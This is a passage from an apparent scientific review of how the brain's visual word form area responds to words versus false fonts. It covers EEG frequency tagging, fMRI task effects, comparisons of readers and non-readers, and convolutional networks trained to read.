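- an extra response of size b − a to every word, which repeats twice a second.

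The first part contributes only at 10 hertz (cycles per second) and its multiples, while the second contributes at 2 hertz and its multiples. Peaks appear at 2, 4, 6 and 8 hertz if the brain distinguishes words from pseudofonts, but not if it responds to them identically, because b − a is then zero.

A 60-second recording separates frequencies a sixtieth of a hertz apart. Most electrical noise spreads across many frequencies, while the response to words falls into a few narrow frequency bins. The researcher can therefore estimate the noise from neighbouring bins and subtract it. This makes the method sensitive enough to detect a response in one person within a few minutes, which is useful with young children.

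The height of the peak depends on the size of b − a but not on its sign. Responses of 4 to pseudofonts and 6 to words give the same peak at 2 hertz as responses of 6 and 4. Researchers usually call this peak a "word-selective response", but by itself it shows only that the brain distinguishes the two kinds of string. It doesn't show whether the VWFA responds more to words or to false fonts, which the fMRI studies disagree about.

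A stream of pseudofonts is also very sensitive to poor matching. If the words contain slightly more ink than the pseudofonts, the amount of ink also changes twice a second, and any part of the brain that responds to ink will produce a peak at the same frequencies as a response to words. Hauk, Marchive and colleagues (2025), in *Word-selective EEG/MEG responses in the English language*, therefore describe words among false letters as a test of coarse discrimination, and words among pseudowords as a test of finer discrimination.

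### Pseudofonts in studies of children and patients

*Developmental changes in neural letter‐selectivity* followed beginning readers for a year and included a control for the coarse contrast between letters and pseudofonts. In two conditions, words or pseudowords appeared among pseudofont strings. In another, strings of familiar keyboard symbols such as & and % appeared among invented symbols. If children's brains distinguish letters from pseudofonts only because letters are familiar shapes, the keyboard symbols should produce a similar response. This condition also helps separate the effects of learning to read from those of growing a year older.

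*Impact of Learning to Read in a Mixed Approach on Neural Tuning* combined pseudofonts with words that children had learned as wholes at school, and with words they had not been taught individually. *Dissociated face- and word-selective intracerebral responses in the human ventral occipito-temporal cortex* applied the method with electrodes inside the brain, recording responses to 30 French words among 30 pseudofont strings, and separately to faces among objects. Such electrodes locate the source of a response far better than electrodes on the scalp do.

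### The test of statistical regularities

In frequency tagging, the brain might also respond to words because they are rarer than the control strings, without recognising them as words. If a researcher uses 30 words and 30 control strings and shows ten strings a second, each word appears 4 times in one minute and each control string 16 times.

Lochy, Rossion and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic and attentional factors*, tested this with 22 French-speaking adults. One condition used 30 control strings, as before, and the other used 120, so that every word and control string appeared four times. The controls were unpronounceable letter strings or pseudowords, not pseudofonts.

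The response to words averaged 0.313 microvolts with 30 control strings and 0.311 with 120. If rarity were responsible, the response should have shrunk or vanished in the second condition. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 4.6 times as likely if repetition made no difference as if it did. The response was about three times as large over the left hemisphere as over the right, and about twice as large among unpronounceable strings as among pseudowords. It was also somewhat larger when the colour task spread attention across the whole string.

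These results support a linguistic explanation, but other experiments have found effects of repetition. Lochy and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by de Rosa and colleagues in which arbitrary groups of strings produced a response even though they differed only in how often they appeared. The response appeared over both hemispheres and did not differ between words and an artificial script. Lochy and colleagues suspect that repetition mattered because the sets contained only a handful of items, which people can learn quickly.

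The studies of children used 20 strings of each type, and the recordings inside the brain used 30. The 2024 experiment makes it less likely that repetition explains their results, but does not rule this out for pseudofonts. A string of invented characters starts out entirely unfamiliar, so seeing it 16 times in a minute might change the response more than it would for a string of letters. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to pseudofonts, using four times as many pseudofont strings as words.

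The method has also given mixed results across languages. A 2021 study of ten English speakers detected a response to words among pseudowords in only about 10 per cent of the data sets. Hauk and colleagues later found a reliable response in 25 English speakers, using EEG and magnetic recordings. The response was largest when words appeared among consonant strings, smaller among other unpronounceable strings and smallest among pseudowords. The earlier study may have detected so few responses partly because its pseudowords differed from the words by a single letter, as "wook" and "dook" differ from "book".

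### Why the fMRI studies disagree

The four fMRI studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task | Blurring | How the researchers chose where to look | Compared with false fonts | Result on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinckier and colleagues | Spot a row of hash signs | 3 mm | Fixed points in a group map | Words and letter strings | Words stronger, especially towards the front; rare letters equal |
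| Twin study | Decide whether two strings match | 6 mm | Group map of letters against digits | Words and letter strings | Words equal; consonant strings weaker |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues | None | 10 mm | Search of the whole brain in a group map | Single familiar characters | False fonts stronger |
| Zhan and colleagues | Spot a star | None | Patches in each person | Words | Words stronger, especially towards the front |

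Across these results, the preference for words weakens and then reverses as blurring increases, but blurring alone does not explain the pattern. Vinckier and colleagues used a group analysis and voxels more than twice as wide as those of Zhan and colleagues, and still found a clear advantage for words towards the front. In the twin study, the blurred group map still showed a weaker response to consonant strings.

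The location of the region doesn't explain the twins' result either. Their VWFA peaked well forward, in the part of the cortex where the other two studies of words found the largest gap between words and false fonts. The researchers also chose the area because it responded more to letters than to digits, which should have favoured letters.

Matching can explain only part of the disagreement. Three of the studies used the same false font or an adaptation of it, but only two found a stronger response to words. Imperfect matching may still have contributed to the strong responses to false fonts in V1, the lingual gyrus and the right hemisphere. It is a more serious concern in van Leeuwen and colleagues' study, which compared characters from real foreign scripts with a mixture of letters, digits and symbols.

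The task best explains the twins' result. False fonts made the comparison measurably harder, the strings stayed on the screen long enough for people to examine them, and the response rose in visual areas that have no special role in reading. Long viewing probably also contributed to the synaesthesia result, along with the use of single characters, which removed the advantage words get from familiar spelling. Resolution matters more for how large and widespread the preference for words appears.

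This ranking comes from comparing experiments that used different people, scanners and images. A direct test would use the same readers and strings and change only the task.

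## How attention and task change the response to false fonts

Two strings that match in every visual property can still lead people to do different things. Someone who sees the word "table" may start to read it even if the task is only to watch for a change of colour. In the Stroop effect, people who try to name the colour of a word's ink cannot help taking in its meaning. Lochy and colleagues also conclude that merely viewing words triggers some processing of them as words. People have nothing to read in a false font, but the matching task in the twin study showed that it can take more effort than letters.

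Reading can increase a region's measured preference for words over false fonts, while a memory task can reduce or reverse it, and drawing better false characters would not correct either error. Suppose a region's response is 5 to a word and 3 to a false font when a person does nothing with either. If reading adds 2 to the response to the word, the preference doubles from 2 to 4. If a memory task adds 1 for the word and 4 for the false font, the responses become 6 and 7, and the preference reverses.

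### When people have to remember the characters

Ludersdorfer, Schurz and colleagues (2013) found a reversal of this kind in *Opposite effects of visual and auditory word-likeness on activity*. They showed 29 German speakers words, pseudowords and false-font strings, and asked them to press a button whenever a string appeared twice in a row (a one-back task). Each string stayed on screen for about 0.8 seconds, and the next one followed three seconds later. At the usual position of the VWFA, false fonts produced the strongest response and words the weakest. About 12 millimetres further forward, false fonts produced almost no response, so the reversal did not extend along the whole region.

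The researchers attribute the reversal to effort. A reader can remember a word by its sound, but has to remember a false-font string as a set of shapes. *The VWFA* (2014) describes matching times consistent with this explanation, from a task in which people judged whether two four-character strings were the same. They recognized that two words were identical as quickly as they noticed that all the letters differed. With consonant strings or Amharic characters, confirming a match took longer, as expected if people check unfamiliar strings one character at a time.

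However, a one-back task does not always reverse the preference. In *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025) used the same images for a one-back task and for a task in which people ignored the images and watched a dot. They found a text-preferring patch in 70 of 82 children and 13 of 14 adults. When they located the patch with one task and measured it during the other, it still responded more to text than to pseudofonts, faces, objects or limbs. The patch was slightly larger in the one-back task, and the patches located with the two tasks overlapped by a little under half of their average size.

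Mitchell and colleagues also showed each image for 0.8 seconds, so viewing time alone cannot explain why their result differs from that of Ludersdorfer and colleagues. But the next image followed after only 0.2 seconds, which gave people less time to rehearse what they had seen. The studies also measured different tissue: Ludersdorfer and colleagues used small spheres at fixed points in a group map, while Mitchell and colleagues used text-selective patches identified in each person. When Mitchell and colleagues averaged their data across people, the preference for text disappeared, so the group map may have hidden a similar preference in the earlier study.

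### The same strings under three tasks

To separate the region's preference from the effects of what people do, Chauhan and colleagues kept the strings the same and changed the instructions. In their 2024 experiment, 16 adults saw English words, pseudowords and false-font strings in BACS-2 or PseudoSloan. Every string had four characters, and nobody saw the same string twice. It appeared for 150 milliseconds, either at the centre of the screen or 3 degrees to one side. In separate runs, participants reported one of three things:

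- whether a dot at the centre of the screen had turned red;
- whether the characters were red rather than grey;
- whether the string was a real word.

The dot task gave people a reason to ignore the strings. The dot changed colour when the string appeared, and the researchers kept adjusting the shade of red so that each person detected the change about 80 per cent of the time. The string vanished before anyone could switch attention to it. In all three tasks, the right answer was "yes" on a third of the trials.

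If the VWFA responds only to what is on the screen, its preference for letters over false fonts should be the same size in every task. If only the task matters, the region should respond most strongly during the word task, whatever string is shown. If the preference comes from feedback that depends on attention, it should vanish when people ignore the strings.

The table shows average responses in the left VWFA as percentage changes in the fMRI signal. "Text" combines words and pseudowords. The figures for the last two tasks are the dot-task averages plus the reported differences between tasks.

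| Task | Text | False fonts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the colour of the dot | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Judge the colour of the characters | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Decide whether the string is a word | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

These results fit neither simple account. The region responded more strongly to text even when people ignored the text, and the data were about 140 times more likely if the two responses differed than if they were equal. People did worse at the dot task when a string appeared at the centre, so those strings may have drawn some attention. But the region also responded more strongly to text when the strings were 3 degrees away from the dot.

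The word task increased the response to text by more than half, and did so in every participant. It also reduced the response to false fonts by nearly half, with a decrease in 12 of the 16. Trying to read therefore roughly tripled the difference between text and false fonts, which violates the assumption of pure insertion that a task adds a fixed amount to every response.

Judging the colour of the characters raised both responses by only about 0.03. These increases were not significant, but the data barely favoured either conclusion, so attention may still have a small effect. If attending to a word were enough to make people read it fully, the response to text should have risen by about 0.13, as it did in the word task.

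Chauhan and colleagues found that the type of string and the task helped to predict the VWFA's response even after they took response times into account. Response times could also explain the pattern in the word task, where people rejected false fonts fastest and took longest over pseudowords, and the VWFA's responses followed the same order. A string that people process for longer can produce a stronger response because the fMRI signal adds up activity over several seconds. In the dot task, response times had no clear relation to the differences between types of string.

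The fonts appear to have been matched well enough for this comparison. Neither V4, an earlier visual area, nor the neighbouring patches that prefer faces or limbs showed a significant preference for text. A crude difference in ink or contrast should have affected some of these areas too.

Chauhan and colleagues located each person's VWFA in separate scans by comparing text with false fonts, faces and limbs during a one-back task, so they had already chosen patches that preferred text to false fonts. The main experiment shows that these patches keep that preference when people ignore the strings, but it does not show how much of the surrounding cortex shares it.

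The effect of the word task also matters when researchers use false fonts as filler. In *Simultaneous cortical responses to multiple written words*, Chauhan, McCook and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people six strings in quick succession. None, one or two of the strings were words, and the rest were in BACS-2, which kept the amount of visual stimulation constant. Participants reported how many words they had seen, and the response of text-selective regions rose steadily with that number. But looking for words is the kind of task that lowered the response to false fonts in the 2024 study. Each added word may therefore have increased the response more than it would have if people had ignored the strings.

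### Squares and circles instead of false fonts

White, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging in word recognition elicits highly specific modulations in visual cortex*, had already found a similar pattern with a cruder control. Fifteen participants saw strings of four letters, or of four squares and circles, up to 9 degrees from the centre. In half the scans they ignored the strings and watched a dot. In the other half they attended to the strings, deciding whether the letters formed a real word, or whether a small gap in a shape was at the top or bottom.

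Attending to letters raised the response by 67 per cent in the posterior VWFA-1 and by 77 per cent in the anterior VWFA-2. Attending to the shapes lowered it by 28 per cent in VWFA-1 and by 82 per cent in VWFA-2. The decrease is surprising because attention usually strengthens responses in visual cortex. White and colleagues knew of no other case in which an image produced a smaller fMRI response when it mattered to the task than when people ignored it.

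Squares and circles match letters in size and line thickness, but they have familiar names and lack the variety of strokes and junctions in an alphabet. More seriously, participants never did the same task on attended letters and attended shapes, so the weaker response could have come from the shapes themselves or from the task of looking for a gap. White and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested meaningless strings during a word task, or words during a task that did not involve language.

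In the 2024 experiment, attending to the colour of false fonts did not lower the VWFA's response, but checking whether they were words did. Attending to a meaningless string is therefore not enough to suppress the response. Finding a gap also lowered it, although the task doesn't involve language, perhaps because finding a gap requires looking closely at a shape's outline and judging colour does not.

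### Tuning or prediction

These results bear on a long dispute about why the VWFA responds to words. Dehaene and Cohen hold that learning to read tunes some of its neurons to letters and common combinations of letters. Price and Devlin (2011), in *The Interactive Account of ventral occipitotemporal contributions to reading*, argue that its neurons respond to shapes in general. In their view, the special response to words comes from an exchange with areas that represent sound and meaning:

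1. Shapes on the page activate neurons in the VWFA, which pass the information on.
2. Areas that have learned to associate those shapes with sounds and meanings become partly active.
3. These areas send back a prediction of the visual input.
4. Any mismatch, called the prediction error, produces further activity until the prediction and the input agree as closely as they can.

The fMRI signal combines the activity from all of these steps. Suppose the visual input contributes 3 for any string. A false font has no learned sound or meaning, so it brings back no prediction and the response stays at 3. A word brings back a prediction, which adds 2, and a small error, which adds 1, for a total of 6. A pseudoword's prediction also adds 2, but it fits badly, so the error adds 3, for a total of 8. This invented example has no neurons tuned to letters, yet it gives the order that Chauhan and colleagues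 found in the word task, with pseudowords highest and false fonts lowest.

On both views, false fonts should therefore produce a weaker response than words when people see them briefly and do little with them. Dehaene and Cohen's explanation is that false fonts lack the features to which the neurons have become tuned, while Price and Devlin's is that they lack the associations that would trigger a top-down prediction.

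Both views also allow unfamiliar strings to produce a stronger response than words. Dehaene and Cohen warn that slow or complex tasks can raise the response to unfamiliar strings, so they recommend brief displays, simple tasks and a correction for response times. Price and Devlin expect a stronger response to consonant strings than to words in a one-back task, because people can't use sound or meaning to help them with the consonants. The same reasoning applies to false fonts, so neither the weak response that Vinckier and colleagues found towards the front nor the strong one that Ludersdorfer and colleagues found can settle the dispute.

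The dot task is more informative because a preference for letters that depended on attention or on trying to read should have disappeared there. The preference survived, which supports Dehaene and Cohen. But Price and Devlin describe the predictions as automatic and unconscious. They cite an experiment in which people saw a picture of a lion too briefly to notice it. The VWFA region then responded less to the written word "LION" than after a picture of something else. If a picture that people don't notice can trigger a prediction, a word that they ignore might do so too.

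Comparing pseudowords with words can test this reply, but the evidence is weak and divided. If automatic predictions caused the preference for letters during the dot task, pseudowords should also have produced a stronger response than words, because the predictions fit them less well. Chauhan and colleagues found that difference in the word task but not in the dot task, where their data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. White and colleagues found a small difference while people watched the dot, 0.04 per cent compared with 0.12 per cent in the word task, and their data were about three times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none.

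The result from the word task is harder to explain by tuning alone, because fixed tuning would not make the response to the same false font fall by nearly half. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that feedback from a language region in the left frontal lobe causes the drop. That region responded only in the word task, when its activity rose for text and fell below its resting level for false fonts. Its trial-to-trial fluctuations also matched the VWFA's more closely in the word task than in the dot task. But correlations do not show which region influences the other. White and colleagues cite recordings from electrodes inside the brain in which a text-selective area distinguished words from pseudowords no later than frontal areas did.

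Dehaene and Cohen accept that feedback can activate the VWFA. For example, it becomes active when literate people decide whether a spoken item is a real word, but not when they listen passively to simple sentences. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the first wave of activity from the eyes is already stronger for letters. Researchers would need electrodes inside the brain or magnetic recordings to answer that, since fMRI is too slow to separate the first wave from later feedback.

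The task may affect sensitivity to spelling more than it affects the preference for letters. In *The Role of Left Occipitotemporal Cortex in Reading*, Mano, Humphries and colleagues (2013) scanned eight people while they named strings aloud or judged the strings' brightness. During naming, pseudowords produced a stronger response than consonant strings in the left occipitotemporal sulcus of all eight people, and words produced a stronger response than consonant strings in or near the sulcus in six. During the brightness task, the stronger response to pseudowords appeared in only two people, and the stronger response to words almost disappeared.

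In the naming task, however, participants read the words and pseudowords aloud but said "junk" to every consonant string, so part of the difference could come from working out a pronunciation. The brightness task was also hard enough to keep accuracy near 75 per cent, which left little attention for reading. Vinckier and colleagues used a much easier task, spotting hash signs, and still found sensitivity to spelling.

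The task can also change what information a region's activity carries. In *Functional Specialization of the Visual Word Form Area During Word Reading* (2026), people judged either the structure or the familiarity of Chinese characters. The pattern of activity in VWFA-1 reflected the characters' visual form in the structure task and their meaning in the familiarity task.

### Prompts as the counterpart of task

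A vision network that only passes activity forward has no equivalent of these attention and task effects. It performs the same number of calculations on a false font as on a word, so if a unit responds more to words, the difference must come from the images or the trained weights.

A vision-language model also receives a prompt, which can serve as a task, such as "What word does this image show?" or "What colour are the characters?" Whether the prompt can change a unit's response depends on where the unit is and when the researcher records it. In many of these models, an image encoder processes the picture before the model combines it with text, so the encoder's activations are the same for every prompt.

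The encoder's output then enters the language model as a series of image tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model processes alongside the text tokens. In many models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If the image comes first, the question cannot change the activations at the image tokens, but the activations at the question's tokens depend on both the image and the question. If the question comes first, it can also change the activations at the image tokens, as can any standing instructions that the software inserts before the image.

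A researcher who compares words with false fonts should therefore use the same prompt for both, in the same position. But the choice of prompt can still affect the result. Suppose a unit responds at 6 to words and 2 to false fonts when the task is to identify the word, but at 3 to both when the task is to identify the colour. A researcher who used only the first prompt would call the unit word-selective, but would find no preference using only the second. Showing every string with both prompts would reveal that the unit's preference for words depends on the prompt, with an interaction of (6 − 2) − (3 − 3) = 4.

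The model's answer can also confound the comparison. If the prompt asks for the word, the model might answer "table" to one image and "I can't read this" to the other. Activations recorded while it writes would then differ partly because the answers differ, much as naming a word differs from saying "junk". The model may also write more about a string it can't identify, so averages over the whole answer would cover different amounts of text. Recording at the last token of the prompt avoids the difference in length, but activations there may already reflect the upcoming answer. If both kinds of string are the same colour, asking for that colour makes the correct answer the same.

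## Keeping the shapes fixed and changing the reader

No false font matches real letters in every visual property. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the same strings to people who can read them and people who can't. If a region responds more strongly in the readers, the images alone can't explain the difference.

People's overall fMRI signals vary for reasons unrelated to reading, so researchers usually compare groups by the difference in response between conditions. Suppose a region responds at 7 to Hebrew words and 4 to scrambled Hebrew words in people who read Hebrew, and at 5 and 4 in people who don't. The difference is 3 in readers and 1 in non-readers. The shapes of the words can account for a difference of 1 in both groups, but the additional 2 in readers depends on the viewer.

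This calculation goes wrong if one group has a stronger signal. A difference of 2 caused entirely by shape would grow to 3 in a group whose signal is 50 per cent stronger. Adding a second script that only the other group can read helps. If French words produce the stronger response in French readers and Chinese words produce it in Chinese readers, signal strength can't explain the reversal, because it can enlarge a difference but not reverse it.

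Even then, the groups differ in more than the ability to read. Readers may pay more attention to a script they know. They have seen its characters many thousands of times, and that exposure might change visual cortex even in someone who couldn't read the script. They usually speak the language too, so they know how the words sound and what they mean. The groups may also differ in schooling and in which other scripts they know.

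### Readers of Hebrew, French and Chinese

Baker and colleagues found a small region that responded more strongly to words and consonant strings than to drawings and digits. Their voxels measured 1.4 by 1.4 by 2 millimetres, about a fourteenth of the average volume in Logothetis's survey. To test whether this preference came from experience, they showed Hebrew words to people who could read Hebrew and people who could not. The region responded more strongly in the readers, whereas an inborn preference for letter-like shapes would have affected both groups equally. But because the region also responds to consonant strings, the readers' stronger response may come from knowing the letters rather than the words.

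*Functional specificity of the visual word form area* shows why the second group matters. Its participants did a one-back task with English words, digits, symbols such as $ and %, geometric shapes, and words in Hebrew, which they did not know. The study concludes that the VWFA responds to symbols in general, and that only the wider network active alongside it is specific to words. However, a one-back task can raise the response to unfamiliar strings. The study also had no group of Hebrew readers, so it could not measure how much knowing Hebrew changes the response to the same words.

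Szwed and colleagues tested French and Chinese readers on words in both scripts. The stronger response to French words in the V1 and V2 of French readers came from the half of this experiment that used French words. Before the scan, each person tried to read aloud 46 words in each script, each shown for a fifth of a second. Both groups could read their own script at this speed. The French participants could not name any Chinese words, but the Chinese participants, who studied at French universities, named 55 per cent of the French ones, so the comparison for French was between fluent and halting readers.

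In the left hemisphere, the slightly later areas V3v and hV4 responded more strongly to Chinese words than to scrambled Chinese words, but only in Chinese readers. V1 and V2 showed no such preference in either group. Each group therefore had an advantage for its own script, in a different part of visual cortex. A generally stronger signal in one group could not produce that pattern. The early advantage for French also appeared when the researchers rearranged the letters into unpronounceable strings, so it depends on letters or their parts rather than on whole words.

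In the fusiform region, Chinese words produced a stronger response than scrambled ones on both sides of the brain, even in the French participants, who couldn't read them. A researcher who had scanned only those participants and relied on the scrambled control could have wrongly reported a word-selective region. In the French participants, the response also extended to the right lateral occipital area, which helps to recognise objects. Comparing them with Chinese readers isolated the effect of experience. Around the left VWFA, the difference between intact and scrambled Chinese words was much larger in the Chinese readers.

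Attention is harder to rule out. Participants watched for a group of six circles, which French and Chinese readers spotted equally often and equally fast. But their performance on this task is weak evidence of how much attention they paid to the words, so Szwed and colleagues also measured responses in the intraparietal sulcus, a region involved in attention. French words produced similar responses there in both groups, which makes attention an unlikely explanation for the result in V1 and V2. Chinese words produced a stronger response there in Chinese readers, so attention may have contributed to the result in V3v and hV4.

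### Familiarity without reading

Monkeys can become familiar with writing without learning to read, so they can be used to test the effect of exposure alone. In *Rapid formation of a word-selective area in macaque IT through visual experience*, two macaques saw the same 30 Chinese words over about 20 sessions. The words varied in size, position and rotation, and each session added ten new words as controls. A word-selective area formed and grew in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, and it responded more strongly to the familiar words than to the new ones.

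The monkeys did not have to do anything with the words, but each group of ten familiar words came with one, two or three drops of juice, so some of the change may reflect the reward. Either way, the words had no pronunciation or linguistic meaning for the monkeys, so a brain region can come to respond more strongly to a familiar script even in an animal that cannot read it. A stronger response in human readers than in non-readers could also come from familiarity with the script.

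Age may also matter. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization. A position paper* describes experiments in which Srihasam and colleagues trained monkeys intensively on letters and numbers. Regions selective for these symbols formed only if the training came early in life.

### Faces and houses as letters

Researchers can also scan the same people before and after they learn to read a script. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues did this with children, but children also mature during their first year at school, which could explain some of the changes. Teaching adults an invented script takes only days or weeks, and the researcher decides which characters they learn and what each one stands for.

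FaceFont uses a photograph of a face as the letter for each speech sound. LearnLab's *Development of a Novel Writing System* explains that if the look of a script determines where the brain processes it, reading FaceFont should rely on the right fusiform gyrus, since faces mostly activate that side. If the connection with spoken language determines the location, the activity should be on the left or both sides. An ordinary false font could not separate these predictions so clearly, because its characters look like letters.

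Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, used photographs of houses instead. English-speaking adults learned this HouseFont well enough to read simple stories at about the speed of people who had learned FaceFont or a script of Korean letters. Houses normally produce a strong response in the parahippocampal place area, which lies nearer the midline, but the effect of learning appeared in the VWFA, where the change between scanning sessions depended on which script people were looking at. This supports the view that the connection with language helps determine the location, and makes it unlikely that the VWFA can learn only from small, thin strokes.

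*Reading faces* (2014) describes a patient with pure alexia after damage to the territory of the VWFA. The patient could not learn more than five pairs of faces and speech sounds, far fewer than the comparison group. If the damaged tissue were needed only for letter-like shapes, the patient should have been able to learn the pairs. This is a single case, though, and the lesion may have extended beyond the VWFA. The result also applies only to scripts in which each face stands for one speech sound.

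How people learn to read a script also affects where the brain responds to it. Learning the same invented script as an alphabet or as a set of whole-word signs increases activity in the left fusiform gyrus, but the response is more left-lateralized after alphabetic training. The shapes are identical, so they can't explain this difference. In *The Nature of a Writing System Shapes the Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms*, Taylor, Jowett and colleagues (2026) taught 24 adults one invented script of each kind. After two weeks, the alphabetic script produced more activity in parietal and frontal areas that link print to sound, while reading the whole-word script relied more on areas further forward in the fusiform gyrus and temporal lobe.

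All of these adults could already read, so they may have processed the new characters with a system that years of reading had built. Training also gives a string of houses a sound and a meaning, which, on Price and Devlin's account, could raise the VWFA's response without any neurons becoming tuned to houses. To see what learning does to the visual stages alone, researchers need a viewer that has never read anything and has no language areas.

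### A network that learns to read

An artificial network can meet both conditions, and Hannagan, Agrawal, Cohen and Dehaene trained a convolutional network to do so in 2021. *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), an account from CEA, the French research organisation behind part of the work, describes two stages. The network first learned to identify pictures of objects and scenes, as a child does before starting school. It then learned to recognise 1,000 written words in different positions, sizes, fonts and cases.

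The researchers built two versions of the network. In one, every unit in a late layer connected to every output. In the other, only some of these units connected to the word outputs, to model the idea that the VWFA is located where it is because of existing connections with language areas. A small set of units became selective for words, particularly in the second version, and lesioning them impaired reading specifically.

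With restricted connections, that result follows partly from the design, because information about words can reach the output only through the chosen units. Ablation is a more demanding test in the fully connected version, where other units could in principle take over. CEA notes that the models also lacked the sounds of words and feedback between areas, both of which affect the human VWFA.

Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, extended the comparison to several scripts. They used CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network whose stages take their names from the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferotemporal cortex). IT has 512 channels, each with a 7-by-7 grid of activations. The next layer, avgIT, averages each grid into one number, and its 512 units then feed the outputs. Training went as follows:

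1. A base network learned to sort about 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, in 50 passes through the set.
2. To make a literate network, the researchers added 1,000 outputs, one for each word, and retrained every layer for 30 more passes on the photographs and 1.3 million images of words.
3. An illiterate twin had an equivalent amount of training, but only on photographs.

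There were 1,300 training images of each word. The French and English ones used Arial or Times New Roman, while the test images used Comic Sans, Courier and Calibri. The researchers trained separate networks on French, English, Chinese, Telugu and Malayalam (the last two are southern Indian languages, each with its own script). They also trained two bilingual types, one on English and French and the other on English and Chinese. They made five copies of each type, for a total of 35 literate networks and five illiterate ones.

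The French networks named 88.2 per cent of the test words correctly. Average accuracy on photographs was 36.8 per cent for the networks trained on photographs alone and only slightly lower, at 36.4 per cent, after words were added. "Reading" here means choosing one of 1,000 labels for an image. The networks learn nothing about how words sound or what they mean, so such knowledge can't explain a difference between the networks trained with and without words.

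### How many units became selective for words

Agrawal and Dehaene counted a unit as word-selective if its response to words exceeded its responses to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations. They used 400 images of words and 100 of each other category. If the standard deviation is that of responses to individual images, the threshold is strict, roughly a d′ of 3.

The controls are much less strict. All four are photographs, so a unit that responds to any row of thin strokes could pass.

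In the illiterate networks, which weren't trained on words, an average of 4.2 of the 512 units passed the test, or 0.8 per cent. In the literate networks, between 40 and 100 passed. All the networks were given the same test, so its weak controls alone can't explain the difference.

The few word-selective units in illiterate networks probably reflect features that words share with objects. *Unveiling the origin of the word-specific area with the object space model* reports that networks trained only to recognise objects can tell many words apart. Objects that such a network represents as similar to words also produce stronger responses in the human VWFA, and a related effect appears in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. Some ImageNet photographs presumably contain shop signs or labels, so an illiterate network may have seen a little writing, but its training did not reward it for telling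 words apart.

### An untrained script as a false font

Telugu is effectively a false font for a network that has learned only French. It has the strokes and spacing of writing, but the network has never had to recognise its characters. Researchers often can't be sure whether a script is unfamiliar to a person or a large model, but here they chose every word image in the training set.

In every network, Agrawal and Dehaene found many more units that were selective for the trained script than for the untrained ones. But the literate networks also responded more to untrained scripts than the illiterate networks did. How much they responded depended on the shapes of the characters. English networks had more units selective for Malayalam than for Chinese, presumably because Malayalam and English both have many rounded characters. Each type of network also had a few units (3 to 17) that were selective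 for an unfamiliar script but not for the one it had learned.

The illiterate twin is a stronger control than the false font. Suppose 80 units in the literate network are selective for French words and 30 for Telugu words, whose script it never learned, while the twin has 4 of each. Subtracting the Telugu count from the French count in the literate network leaves 50 units, while subtracting the twin's French count leaves 76. The first subtraction removes units that changed when the network learned French letters but also respond to similar shapes in Telugu. Using a false font as the control can therefore undercount the units changed by learning, even if its characters match the letters perfectly.

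The illiterate twin never trained on dark print against a plain background, so some of the literate network's new units may have adapted to print in general. A network trained on just as many words in another script is a better comparison. Agrawal and Dehaene compared Telugu and Malayalam networks by measuring how differently each responded to the two characters in a pair. From the V4 layer onwards, each network separated the pairs better in the script it had learned. The same images produced opposite results in the two networks, so neither differences in shape nor general training on print can explain them. Telugu and Malayalam readers show the same pattern when they judge how different two characters look.

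Networks that learned two languages are harder to interpret. In those trained on English and French, which share an alphabet, almost every word-selective unit responded to both languages. In those trained on English and Chinese, 75 per cent of the Chinese-selective units also responded to English, and 84 per cent of the English-selective units also responded to Chinese. Bilingual readers scanned at 7 tesla show a similar division. These networks learned only 500 words per language, instead of 1,000, so their unit counts are not directly comparable with those of single-language networks.

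Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights can expose another kind of error. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of text-only language models with saved copies from different stages of training. It measures how much worse a model predicts unpronounceable strings than real words, in bits per byte of text. In one model, the gap was 5.88 bits before training began, because the software splits unpronounceable strings into many more pieces than real words. The gap was 4.38 bits at the end of training, which could be mistaken for knowledge of spelling without the earlier measurement. After correcting for the splitting, the study found a gap that grew during training.

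Researchers can make an illiterate twin of a model only if they can repeat its training without words, and no such twin exists for the large pretrained models that Honarmand and colleagues studied.

### How the units code letters

To recognise a word, the network must encode the order of its letters as well as their identities, since FORM and FROM contain the same four letters. It must do this wherever the word appears in the image. Agrawal and Dehaene found that most word-selective units in avgIT respond to one or a few letters at a particular distance from the beginning or end of the word. For example, a unit might respond to O when it is second from the left, and so respond to FORM but not to FROM.

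To find out how this arises, they placed a unit's preferred letter among copies of a letter it did not prefer, as in "oxxx" or "xxox". They varied the letter's place in the string and the string's place in the image separately. The table gives the share of units in each layer that were word-selective and, for the French network, how many of those units tracked each kind of position.

| Layer | Word-selective units | Of these, tied to a place in the image | Of these, tied to a place in the word |
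|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.02% | 100% | 0% |
| V2 | 0.6% | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 1.76% | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 3.61% | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| avgIT | 13.6% | 3.4% | 83.1% |

The remaining units responded to a letter at any position or had a mixed pattern. The change from a place in the image to a place in the word relies on blank space, in three steps:

1. Some units in V2 and V4 respond to certain letters only if there is a blank on one side. Agrawal and Dehaene call these "space bigrams", because they detect a pair of characters of which one is a space. Each covers only a small part of the image.
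2. A unit in IT combines several of these from neighbouring parts of the image. It can then respond to an initial G, for example, over a wider range of positions.
3. Units for letters in the middle of a word receive positive input from letter detectors and negative input from space bigrams. They respond to their letter unless it stands at an edge.

Strings with gaps between the letters, such as "x o x", supported this account. The V2 and V4 units responded to their letter in the middle of the string, because it now had a blank beside it. The IT units still responded only when the letter was in the right place in the whole string.

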